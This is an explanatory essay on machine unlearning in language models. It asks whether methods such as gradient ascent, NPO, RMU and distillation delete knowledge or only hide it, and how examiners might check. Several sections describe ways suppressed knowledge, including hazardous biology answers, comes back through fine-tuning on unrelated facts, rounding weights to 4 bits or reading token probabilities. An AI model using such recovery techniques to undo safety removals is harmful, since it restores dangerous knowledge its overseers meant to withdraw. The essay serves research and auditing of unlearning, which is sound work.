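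Here C describes which keys usually occur, and u is proportional to the gap between the current output and the desired one. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues replaced true facts with false ones, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. Afterwards the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one almost every time, and 96.4 percent of the time when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have stayed the same, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before the edits.

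These results are good evidence that edits can have precise effects, but the formula generally makes a slight change to every entry in W, which has about 10 million entries in this model. ROME edits also work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Meng and colleagues also did not study numerical knowledge, which is the kind that matters in the alloy report.

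In one study, locating a fact in a model barely helped predict how well an edit would work at a given layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They used causal tracing to find the layers that mattered most for each fact, edited the fact at nine different layers, and measured how well each edit worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit.

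Many of the facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to other layers easily overrode them. Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the editing task, including erasing a fact and amplifying it. Causal tracing results were related to editing success in only one variant, which they had designed to match causal tracing, and even there the choice of layer mattered much more.

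This is compatible with the broader finding that feed-forward layers matter for facts. Causal tracing shows which vectors carry the answer during a computation, which may differ from where the weights store it. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), which reviews later research on probing and editing, still counts feed-forward layers as a place where models store facts. But Hase and colleagues showed that an engineer can change a model's answer without editing the place where the fact appears to be. An official therefore can't take a changed answer as proof that the engineer found the original fact, let alone removed it.

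### Single neurons and separate routes

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) present the strongest recent evidence for localization. They looked for individual neurons that respond to one person, place or other entity. For each of 200 famous entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked all neurons by how strongly and consistently each responded. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has about half a million feed-forward neurons, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six layers for 99 percent of the entities.

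The researchers then multiplied the activity of the Barack Obama neuron by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. The researchers also replaced the entity's name in a question with "X" and activated its neuron. A right answer was then among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3 percent of the questions, compared with 1.8 percent when they activated another entity's neuron. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, and the Paris neuron responded to the city's name in several languages.

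The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other models tested. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the neurons seem to give access to facts that are stored elsewhere. Silencing the Obama neuron suppresses facts about him in general, so it could not remove one secret and leave the rest of his biography. Some entities also share a neuron, as Japan does with the Empire of Japan, and Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid.

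A second line of research suggests that a network can retrieve one fact by several separate routes. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested the same facts in different formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, true-or-false statements and two-step questions. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of neurons and attention components whose removal would spoil that answer and little else.

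They found such sets in all four models they examined. In OLMo-2-7B, for example, when they tested facts about countries' official languages, removing the set for one format lowered accuracy in that format by 29 to 89 percent, but changed accuracy on the same facts in other formats by at most 8 percent. The search did not allow the sets for one fact to overlap, but the sets were almost completely separate even without that rule.

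Elhelo and colleagues found a similar split when they followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B. They looked at cases where the model could already answer a question about a fact in one format and was generally competent in a second. In 47.9 percent of those cases, it still failed to give the fact in the second format.

The separate routes can also compensate for each other. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the set for one format reduced accuracy on facts about landmarks by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered immediately, but by only 12 to 30 percent when it reasoned in writing first. The researchers attribute the smaller loss to the model using the sets for other formats when it reasons in writing.

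Most of this evidence concerns famous people and simple facts that the models already recalled reliably. An obscure number in a laboratory archive may be stored differently, though not necessarily in a way that makes it easier to find. Elhelo and colleagues cite Feng, Russell and Steinhardt's finding that models store facts learned in fine-tuning redundantly across layers. The laboratory's model would have learned the failure temperature through fine-tuning.

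### Damage to facts that nobody asked to remove

If facts share parts of a network, removing some should harm others. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*. They took the internal vectors that a model produces for the names of different entities, rescaled them to remove what all names have in common, and counted two entities as overlapping if their vectors were nearly parallel in at least one layer. They then used standard unlearning algorithms to remove one group of entities and tested the model on entities outside that group. Another AI model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

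They repeated this for two models, two algorithms and three subject areas, and averaged the results:

| Entities removed | Fall in score for the entities being watched | Fall in score for unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for their overlap with the watched entities | 0.331 | 0.082 |
| The same number, chosen at random | 0.052 | 0.027 |

In one test on terms for social groups, the score for the watched entities fell from 0.850 to 0.281, a bigger drop than for the entities the researchers were deliberately removing. In another example, a damaged model repeated the word "known" over and over when asked what Nintendo is. The names of overlapping entities usually shared little text, so someone reading the list of removals could not easily have predicted which other entities would be damaged.

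The experiment shows that removal can harm specific bystanders, but it only suggests that superposition is the reason. Both kinds of removal covered the same number of entities, but Li and colleagues did not check that the model forgot them equally thoroughly, so more effective unlearning may explain part of the difference. They also measured overlap between vectors, not weights, although they describe the entities as sharing "parameter subspaces". The overlap also depends on context. In a sample of 30 pairs, the vectors for the names alone were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.9996. Across the names and the questions containing them, the similarity averaged only 0.26, about twice that of unrelated pairs.

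After unlearning, the laboratory would therefore have to test the model on topics that seem unrelated to the alloy, whereas nobody has to recheck page 30 of a report after cutting a sentence on page 12.

### Is knowledge "distributed, not localized"?

People often say that unlearning is difficult because a model's knowledge is distributed across its weights. For example, *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy technologies, describes a model's parameters as "a complex mixture of the whole training dataset".

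This is a fair description of how training works, since each correction changes millions of weights and each weight receives corrections from countless texts. But it overstates how evenly facts are spread across the weights. If every weight mattered equally for every fact, silencing one neuron out of half a million could not block facts about Obama while leaving facts about Trump almost unaffected. ROME also could not have made a model place the Space Needle in Paris with so little effect on similar subjects.

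This partial localization helps with correcting a model's answers but is much less useful for declassification. Cutting a sentence from a report works because the sentence contains everything the page says about the failure temperature, and very little else. The components that researchers have found in networks fall short in both respects. The Obama neuron affects far more than any single fact, while the sets that Elhelo and colleagues found are more specific but support only one way of asking for a fact. An official would need to know that the engineer had found every place that supports the secret, and none of these methods produces a complete list.

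In the alloy example, suppose an engineer finds and disables the neurons the model uses to answer "At what temperature does the alloy fail?" The model may then give a wrong number for every rewording of that question, because Elhelo and colleagues found that a set of neurons usually works for new wordings within the same format. A user could still offer the model 380, 412 and 450 °C as choices, ask whether it is true that the alloy fails at 412 °C, or ask whether a bracket made of it would survive in a 430 °C exhaust. A user could also ask which alloy fails at 412 °C, and Meng and colleagues found that this reverse direction needs its own edit. If the alloy had its own neuron, as some famous entities do, silencing it might block all these questions, but the model would probably also lose the alloy's density and corrosion resistance, which the laboratory wanted to share.

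## Do unlearning methods delete knowledge or cover it up?

The most common unlearning methods mostly cover knowledge up. The unlearned model gives wrong or empty answers, but a little more training often restores the right ones, and sometimes rounding the weights is enough. Some newer methods resist this recovery much better. Facts learned late in training can also be easier to remove than facts learned early.

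### What the methods minimize

An engineer does not need to know where a network stores a fact in order to unlearn it. Unlearning corrects the weights step by step, like ordinary training, but it minimizes a different quantity:

L_forget + λ × L_retain

L_forget is computed on the forget set and is small when the model does badly there, for example when it gives "412" a low probability after "the alloy fails at". L_retain is computed on the retain set and is small when the model still does well on material that should stay, such as the alloy's density. The number λ sets the balance between the two, and raising it protects the retained material more but limits the forgetting.

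*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two common choices for L_retain. The engineer can continue ordinary training on the retain set, or penalize the model for departing from the original model's predictions on that set. Unlearning methods differ more in how they define L_forget.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. If p is the probability the model gives the correct token, ordinary training lowers the loss −ln p. Gradient ascent raises that loss, so its L_forget is ln p, which has no lowest value. Cutting p from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers L_forget by about 2.3, and cutting it from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers it by another 2.3. Training therefore keeps lowering p long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which can damage the rest of the model's knowledge.

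Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits that push. It adapts a technique that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it uses only rejected answers, which come from the forget set. It compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same text. In its simplest setting,

L_forget = 2 ln(1 + p/p₀)

This term starts at about 1.39, when p equals p₀. It falls to 0.19 when p is a tenth of p₀, and it can't go below zero. Once the answer has become unlikely, making it even less likely barely lowers the term, so the term has less and less effect on the weights.

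Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal vectors instead of its answers. The engineer picks one layer and a random direction u. If h is the vector that the model produces in that layer, h₀ the vector that the original model produced for the same text, and c a fixed length, then

L_forget = |h − cu|² and L_retain = |h − h₀|²

The first term pulls the vector for any forget-set text towards the random direction, and the second keeps the vector for any retain-set text where it was. Afterwards, a question about the alloy's failure temperature produces something close to noise in that layer, so the later layers receive little usable information.

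These terms all measure answers or internal vectors on particular texts, not whether the weights still hold the fact. Training can therefore satisfy them with any change to the weights that alters those measurements. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, point out that a small change near the model's output can sharply lower its accuracy while leaving the deeper layers almost unchanged.

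Deletion needs a stricter definition, and Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer one. If an unlearning method has removed a fact, the resulting weights should not depend on what the fact was. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training material.

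A properly redacted alloy report passes this test. Once an editor has deleted "412" from the file, the page looks the same in most fonts as it would if the number had been 431. Nobody can directly calculate the mutual information for a large model, so researchers look for signs that it is greater than zero.

### Bringing back some facts by training on others

The obvious relearning test is to train an unlearned model on the forget set again and see how quickly it recovers. But it is hard to tell whether a recovered fact was still in the weights or was learned during the retraining.

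Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by using unrelated facts. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help you work out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. They divide such facts into five groups of 157 and make the model unlearn them all. Then they fine-tune it on four of the groups and ask it about the fifth. If the model can answer, the knowledge must still have been in its weights, because the fine-tuning never supplied it. The test works because unlearning tends to suppress all the facts in a similar way, so reversing the suppression for some reverses it for the rest.

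They mainly used Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and three sets of facts that it had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. These covered the dates of 20th-century events, general exam questions, and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They tried gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and a simpler method that trains the model on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they allowed each method to reduce the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5 percent.

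After the fine-tuning, the unlearned models reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions had four possible answers and a model could get about a quarter of them right by guessing. Still, accuracy returned close to its original level. Stronger unlearning did not help much. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained material fell to 25 percent, fine-tuning still recovered the event dates.

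A fourth set of facts gave a different result once its data was corrected. It paired random names with random years of birth, which the researchers had to teach the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. In an early version of the paper, these facts were recovered too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birth years. With the corrected data, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35 percent for the other two methods.

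A recovery rate below 35 percent means accuracy was also below 35 percent, since the original model can't have scored more than 100 percent. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2 percent after the same fine-tuning. Gradient ascent and training on wrong answers therefore left little or nothing that this test could detect.

Failing to recover facts is weaker evidence than recovering them, because a better test might succeed. To find out how much their test could miss, Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to still contain the facts it had supposedly unlearned. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half still held everything. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 percent, and the test brought it back to 83 percent. They warn that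 the test could still miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

### Rounding the weights

People who run a model on modest hardware often round its weights to save memory, which engineers call quantization. With N bits per weight, the allowed values are multiples of a step size Δ, and

rounded w = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a group of weights whose largest value is 200. With 4 bits, the step size is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning had moved a weight from 3 to 5, rounding would erase the difference. With 8 bits, the step size is about 1.6, and the two values would stay distinct.

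They tested how this affects unlearned models, using news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The table gives their results for the novels. The copying score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the novel's wording, and the last column measures how well the model answers questions about related material it should have retained.

| Model | Copying score | Copying score after 4-bit rounding | Score on retained material, before rounding |
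|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Reference model, fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent with no retain term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 |
| Gradient ascent, penalized for changed predictions | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 |
| NPO plus training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
| NPO, penalized for changed predictions | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 |

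Before rounding, all four methods with a retain term seem to work, since the resulting models' copying scores are no higher than the reference model's. After rounding to 4 bits, three of the four models copy the novels nearly as well as the original model. Across both collections, models unlearned with a retain term kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before rounding, and 83 percent after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. Rounding did not restore the knowledge after gradient ascent with no retain term, but only because that method had destroyed the model.

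This happens because unlearning changes the weights very little. Engineers use small steps and a retain term to avoid damaging the model. Zhang and colleagues note that three popular benchmarks use step sizes of at most 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B. Many weights therefore round to the same values before and after unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues tried larger steps, restricted to the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. Combining this with gradient ascent and training on the retain set kept the copying score at 0.0 after rounding. But the model's score on a truthfulness test, measured before rounding, fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

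Rounding does not restore every kind of fact. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained a model to memorize these details, then applied unlearning methods to some of them. Rounding the weights restored little. But from the probabilities the model computes for each possible token, they could recover up to 97 percent of the postcodes after one version of gradient ascent, although the same model usually gave nonsense when asked for them directly. The probabilities still depended on the right answer, so the method failed the mutual-information test.

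### When the damage lasts

Xu and colleagues tested whether stronger unlearning is harder to reverse than mild unlearning, using several models, including Yi-6B, which has 6 billion weights. In one experiment they applied 100 removal requests to Yi-6B in a row, for scientific abstracts and computer code, using gradient ascent with no retain term. They then briefly fine-tuned the model on the forget set. The original model's accuracy was 78.9 percent on the forget set and 65.5 percent on the retain set.

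| Step size | Forget set after unlearning | Retain set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning | Retain set after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

With the two smaller step sizes, the model looked ruined but recovered completely after relearning, while the largest step size did ruin it. The relearning used the forget set, so it could have taught the model that material again. But performance on the retain set also recovered, from 6.2 to 65.0 percent in one case, although the relearning did not include that data. Most of the retain-set knowledge must have survived in the weights while the model appeared to have lost it.

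Xu and colleagues want unlearning to be permanent for the forget set and harmless to everything else. They came close in one set of experiments with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 37.8 percent and rose to only 46.9 percent after relearning, while accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5 to 55.9 percent. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" matters because this relearning test used only retained material, and in their main experiments, relearning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

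### Relearning from harmless text

An unlearned model can also recover removed facts when it is trained on text that contains none of them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that this depends more on the form of the sentences than on whether the text is about the same subject, which researchers had thought was the main factor.

They used a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of harmless questions and answers, and asked it for the unlearned authors' full names. One set was about the unlearned authors but asked for other facts, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, in the same form as the test, but for different authors.

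After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about the same authors restored none of the names, even though the text contained them, while training on the questions about different authors restored names after a few updates. Yoon and colleagues also repeated an earlier Harry Potter experiment, training the model for the same amount on each text. Meaningless filler then worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

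These results suggest that someone could accidentally undo unlearning by fine-tuning a released model on ordinary text that resembles the removed text in form. Rewriting the forget set in many different sentence forms before unlearning it made the facts much less likely to return, which suggests a partial defence.

### Networks small enough to read

In large models, researchers have to infer what knowledge remains after unlearning from how the model behaves. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, could inspect the weights directly because they used two-layer networks. Each network learned to recognize certain combinations of inputs, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". Each combination stands in for a fact and appears as a visible pattern in the first layer's weights.

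They used gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation to make the networks unlearn one combination while still recognizing the others. The task-vector method works out how extra training on the combination would change the weights and subtracts that change. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only examples without the unwanted combination.

The researchers measured the distance between the combination's pattern before and after unlearning, from 0 (the same) to 1 (unrelated). They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 passes over data containing only the other combinations.

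| Method | Distance between the old and new patterns | Median passes until recovery | Networks that did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | none recovered | 100% |

Gradient ascent left the pattern almost untouched, even though the network no longer recognized the combination at all. Small changes elsewhere were enough to block recognition. Fine-tuning on the other combinations moved the weights almost entirely along the line of the change that unlearning had made, which suggests that the remaining knowledge pulls the weights back towards their old arrangement.

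Kodama and colleagues studied toy networks and have not yet shown that large models behave the same way. But their result is the most direct evidence that a network can stop using a fact while still storing it, and it is consistent with the less direct evidence from language models.

### Facts that a model learned late

The birthday experiment is the best evidence that unlearning can delete knowledge. A common method may be able to remove a fact that a model learned by fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The pretrained knowledge was about real people and landmarks, and the fine-tuned knowledge was about invented ones. Under NPO with identical settings, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the forget set, while the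 pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly.

They also give a mathematical reason. Suppose that γ is how far the model's score on the unwanted material has to fall. For fine-tuned knowledge, an engineer can achieve this without any loss of other knowledge by going back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, no such earlier version exists, and under certain assumptions the loss on other material is at least

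μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where μ, K and ε₀ are constants and the whole expression is greater than zero. When γ is large, the first part dominates, so removing twice as much costs roughly four times as much.

The proof assumes that the engineer wants to keep only what the model knew before fine-tuning. The laboratory, which would probably start from a public model and fine-tune it on the archive, wants to keep most of what the model learned afterwards. Returning to the public weights would certainly remove the number 412, but it would also remove everything the model had learned from the 400 papers, which is like withholding the whole report instead of redacting it.

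Knowledge that a model learned late can also be hard to remove. The Harry Potter text that returned after rounding, the invented authors' names and the 400 people's postcodes were all learned through fine-tuning. The postcodes most resemble the birthdays, since both are random details about invented people. The relearning test recovered almost none of the birthdays after gradient ascent, but inspecting the model's probabilities recovered most of the postcodes. Nobody has tried both tests on the same model, so the birthdays may have been less thoroughly deleted than they seemed.

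The experiment also can't show whether the birthdays were easier to remove than the historical dates because the model learned them late or because they have no connection with anything else it knows. The model also learned the alloy's failure temperature late, but 400 papers depend on that figure. Chew and colleagues expect knowledge entangled with other useful knowledge to be harder to remove.

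Their results also show incomplete removal in LLaVA. After RMU, the model's score for recognizing the unwanted subjects in pictures fell from 74.9 to 4.5 percent, but its score on the same kind of question in text alone fell only from 79.9 to 74.1 percent. A reviewer who tested the model only with pictures would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### How much better the newer methods are

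The older methods are easy to undo. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes a typical case. Plain NPO reduced the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B on questions about hazardous biology to 26 percent, roughly the level of guessing, but three passes of relearning brought it back to 51 percent.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) traces the weakness to where the older methods make their changes. When a model reads forget-set text, its internal vectors vary most along directions that it also uses for ordinary text, such as those for common words and broad topics. The older methods put 33 to 41 percent of the examined change into the 50 most prominent directions, and relearning put 34 percent of its own change there. Relearning therefore easily reverses the older methods' changes, and because ordinary text uses the same directions, those changes also damage other abilities.

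Before each update, RepSelect shrinks the changes in those shared directions to about 6 percent of their original size. Sondej and colleagues tested it on three models and five sets of material that the models already knew from pretraining. Each method stopped once it had altered the model's predictions on ordinary text by the same small amount. The researchers then measured how far the probability of the unwanted answers remained below its original level after relearning. This reduction was 4 to 40 times as large for RepSelect as for five older methods, including NPO and RMU. That is a large improvement, but in some tests almost none of the older methods' reduction survived relearning, so even a large multiple of it can leave part of the knowledge in place.

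Another approach, weight-space regularization, tries to move the unlearned weights further from the original ones. The rounding results suggest why this might help. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed it in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) credits them with linking the distance between the two sets of weights to how readily a model relearns. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) pursues a similar idea by repeatedly shrinking the weights and mixing in random noise.

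However, distance from the original model alone doesn't reliably show whether unlearning will last. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a model can move far because unlearning has damaged weights that the retained material needs, while a smaller change to the right weights can resist recovery well. Stronger constraints can also harm retained knowledge. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), which tests a different constraint on training, a weak setting left the model highly vulnerable to recovery. A setting 100 times as strong reduced the vulnerability but began to lower accuracy on material the model was meant to retain.

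How training computes its updates also matters. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) replaces the usual rule, which adjusts each weight separately, with one that considers whole blocks of weights. The researchers unlearned a tenth of a dataset, then fine-tuned the model on a tenth of the removed material. With NPO and the new rule, the model stayed close to the reference model throughout the relearning, which is about the best result possible on this test.

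The strongest case for real removal comes from distillation, which also did best in the small networks. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether perfect behaviour is enough to show that knowledge is gone. They trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model until the two models' outputs were practically identical, and trained a fresh model with random weights to imitate the reference model in the same way.

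All three models now behaved alike, but when fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference model. The fresh model learned it at almost the same speed as the reference model. Experiments with arithmetic gave the same pattern. Two models can therefore give matching answers even though one still holds the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, so a model's answers alone can't prove that an unlearning method worked.

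In practice, engineers who want a model to unlearn something usually have no reference model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher and trained a fresh model on its outputs. The new model learned to match those outputs without inheriting the teacher's weights, which still encoded Korean. It relearned Korean far more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a reference model.

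Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version that only partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights before the distillation:

scrambled weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Here β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, the weights stay as they were, and as α approaches 1, almost nothing of the old model remains. Higher values of α remove more but require more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60 to 80 percent as much compute to produce.

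That makes distillation the best method so far by this measure, but it takes only modestly less work than training again from scratch. The clearest results come from very small models and involve broad abilities, such as a language or multiplication, rather than a single number. The new model also learns whatever its teacher's outputs still reveal, so if the laboratory's unlearned model occasionally produced 412 during distillation, the new model could learn it.

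Designers can also build a model to be easier to clean. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model with separate parts that engineers can switch off. After they did so, the model relearned Harry Potter about as slowly as a model that had never trained on it.

### How far the black-box comparison holds

An unlearned model is often like a PDF with a black box over live text. In both cases, the information is hidden from users but still in the file, and the result can pass a casual inspection. Routine processing can then expose the secret accidentally. Google's automatic text version revealed the hidden passages in the British submarine report, and rounding a model's weights to 4 bits, an equally ordinary step for people who run models, can expose what unlearning hid.

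Converting a redacted page to a plain image removes its hidden text, but a similar conversion of model weights, to a lower-precision format, can bring hidden information back. This can happen because rounding the weights removes the small changes that unlearning made to hide the information.

The comparison also makes unlearning sound more uniform than it is. A black box leaves all the text under it intact, but what remains after unlearning depends on the method, the kind of fact and the test. It ranges from nearly all of the historical dates to almost no detectable trace of the birthdays. "Covered up" is a fair description of the result when gradient ascent, NPO and RMU are applied to pretrained knowledge, but not of a distilled model that relearns no faster than the reference model.

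Redaction and unlearning differ most in how a failure can be fixed. An editor who finds text under a black box can delete it, and a colleague can search the file to confirm that it is gone. An engineer who finds that a model still holds a fact it was meant to unlearn can't delete it separately, because the fact and the changes that suppress it are in the same weights.

To match a model retrained without the deleted data, an unlearned model may also have to learn something new. Dolgova and colleagues prove, for a simple network, that leaving out even a tiny part of the training data can lead the network to rely on a feature that the original never learned. In their experiments with image classifiers, models that did well on standard unlearning measures often failed to learn what they needed to match the retrained model. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the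 Lens of Mode Connectivity*, similarly conclude that most unlearning methods produce models that work differently from retrained ones. They also found that removing more knowledge from larger models is harder.

The laboratory can be certain that 412 is gone only if it uses weights that were never trained on it. It could return to the public model it started from, or train again without the sentence and every paper that reveals the number. Distillation might preserve more of the model's knowledge of metallurgy, but the laboratory would be relying on the fact that every recovery test it tried had failed, whereas the editor of the report can search the file for "412".

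## Can anyone check weights the way a reviewer reads a page?

Nobody can check a model's weights by reading them. Printed at 500 to a page, 70 billion weights would fill 140 million pages, roughly the size of the Pentagon's paper backlog, and reading them at a page a minute without breaks would take about 266 years. The reader would also learn nothing, because a single weight, such as −0.0173, has no meaning by itself.

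Examiners therefore rely on indirect methods. They can question the model, measure how well it predicts the secret text, study its internal vectors, or compare it with a reference model that never saw the secret. Each method can show that a secret is still in the weights, but a result that finds nothing is much harder to interpret.

### Questioning the model

Suppose an examiner asks the laboratory's cleansed model 3,000 questions about the alloy, drawn independently from a large pool, and the model never reveals the failure temperature. If it leaks on a share p of the questions in the pool, the chance of seeing no leak in 3,000 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest leak rate that the test can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

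(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The examiner can be 95 percent confident that the model leaks on fewer than about 0.1 percent of such questions. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million questions, which software could submit.

This works only if the questions are independent. If the examiner wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a question, the test effectively contains only 30 questions. The limit then rises from 0.1 percent to about 9.5 percent.

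The limit also applies only to the kinds of question in the pool. A test with three thousand open questions in English sets no limit for multiple-choice questions, questions in Korean, or requests to write a computer program that simulates the alloy. Someone who wants the secret will not draw questions at random from the pool, and may look for the kinds that the examiner left out.

Even a small change to a test item can matter. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, showed this with image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories. They made the classifiers unlearn half of the training pictures in one category, and trained reference models without those pictures. They then made slightly altered copies of each unlearned picture and compared how often the two models put them in the right category:

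residual knowledge = share the unlearned model gets right / share the reference model gets right

A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still holds traces of the picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, more than 7 percent of the unlearned pictures showed such traces after very slight changes. In a smaller experiment, one unlearning method came within an average of 3.2 percentage points of the reference model on four standard measures, but its ratio stayed above 1. An examiner who used only those measures would have missed the problem.

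Hsu and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that some disagreement on altered inputs is unavoidable unless the unlearned model is equivalent to a retrained one. They leave open how to extend the measure to text, where a slight change might be a synonym or a typo. Their percentages therefore don't carry over to language models, but the experiment is good evidence that a model can pass every item in a test and fail on close variants of those items.

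A model can also give the right answer by chance. If a model with no information about the alloy picked whole numbers at random between 350 and 450 °C, it would output 412 about 30 times in 3,000 answers. An examiner therefore needs to know how often a model not trained on the secret would give the right answer.

### Searching for memorized text

An examiner who has the secret documents can feed them to the model and measure how well it predicts each word. A model usually predicts text it was trained on better than similar text it wasn't. Membership inference uses this difference to try to determine whether a particular document was in the training data.

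Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, use a simple score of this kind:

score = loss of the model under test / loss of the original public model

Dividing by the public model's loss adjusts for some documents being harder to predict than others. A low score suggests that fine-tuning made the model familiar with the text. On the small models in the study, measuring the loss took about 0.03 seconds per document, so an examiner could check the laboratory's 401 documents in seconds, or a much larger archive in a day.

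The score measures how familiar the wording is, not whether the model can produce the secret fact. Unlearning could make the sentence in the alloy report look unfamiliar while the model could still produce the number because of the 400 related papers. A more direct test is to compute the probability of every three-digit number after "the alloy fails at" and see where 412 ranks among the 900 candidates. If it ranked first, that would be strong evidence of a leak, but a middling rank would be reassuring only for that wording. Hu and colleagues recovered postcodes from a model that usually answered with nonsense, which shows why probabilities are worth checking as well as answers.

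### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network between the question and the answer. One of their older tools is the probe, a small program trained to predict a property from the model's internal vectors. An examiner could train a probe on hundreds of alloys with published failure temperatures, then apply it to the model's vector for the secret alloy. If the probe predicts about 412 °C, the vector carries the information. If it doesn't, the information may be absent, or it may be stored in a form that this probe can't detect.

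Probing can detect knowledge that a model no longer expresses. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares a model's internal vectors before and after unlearning, and separates the information about the forgotten data that was erased from the information that both versions share. Some information often remained after unlearning, and models that kept more of it were easier to attack.

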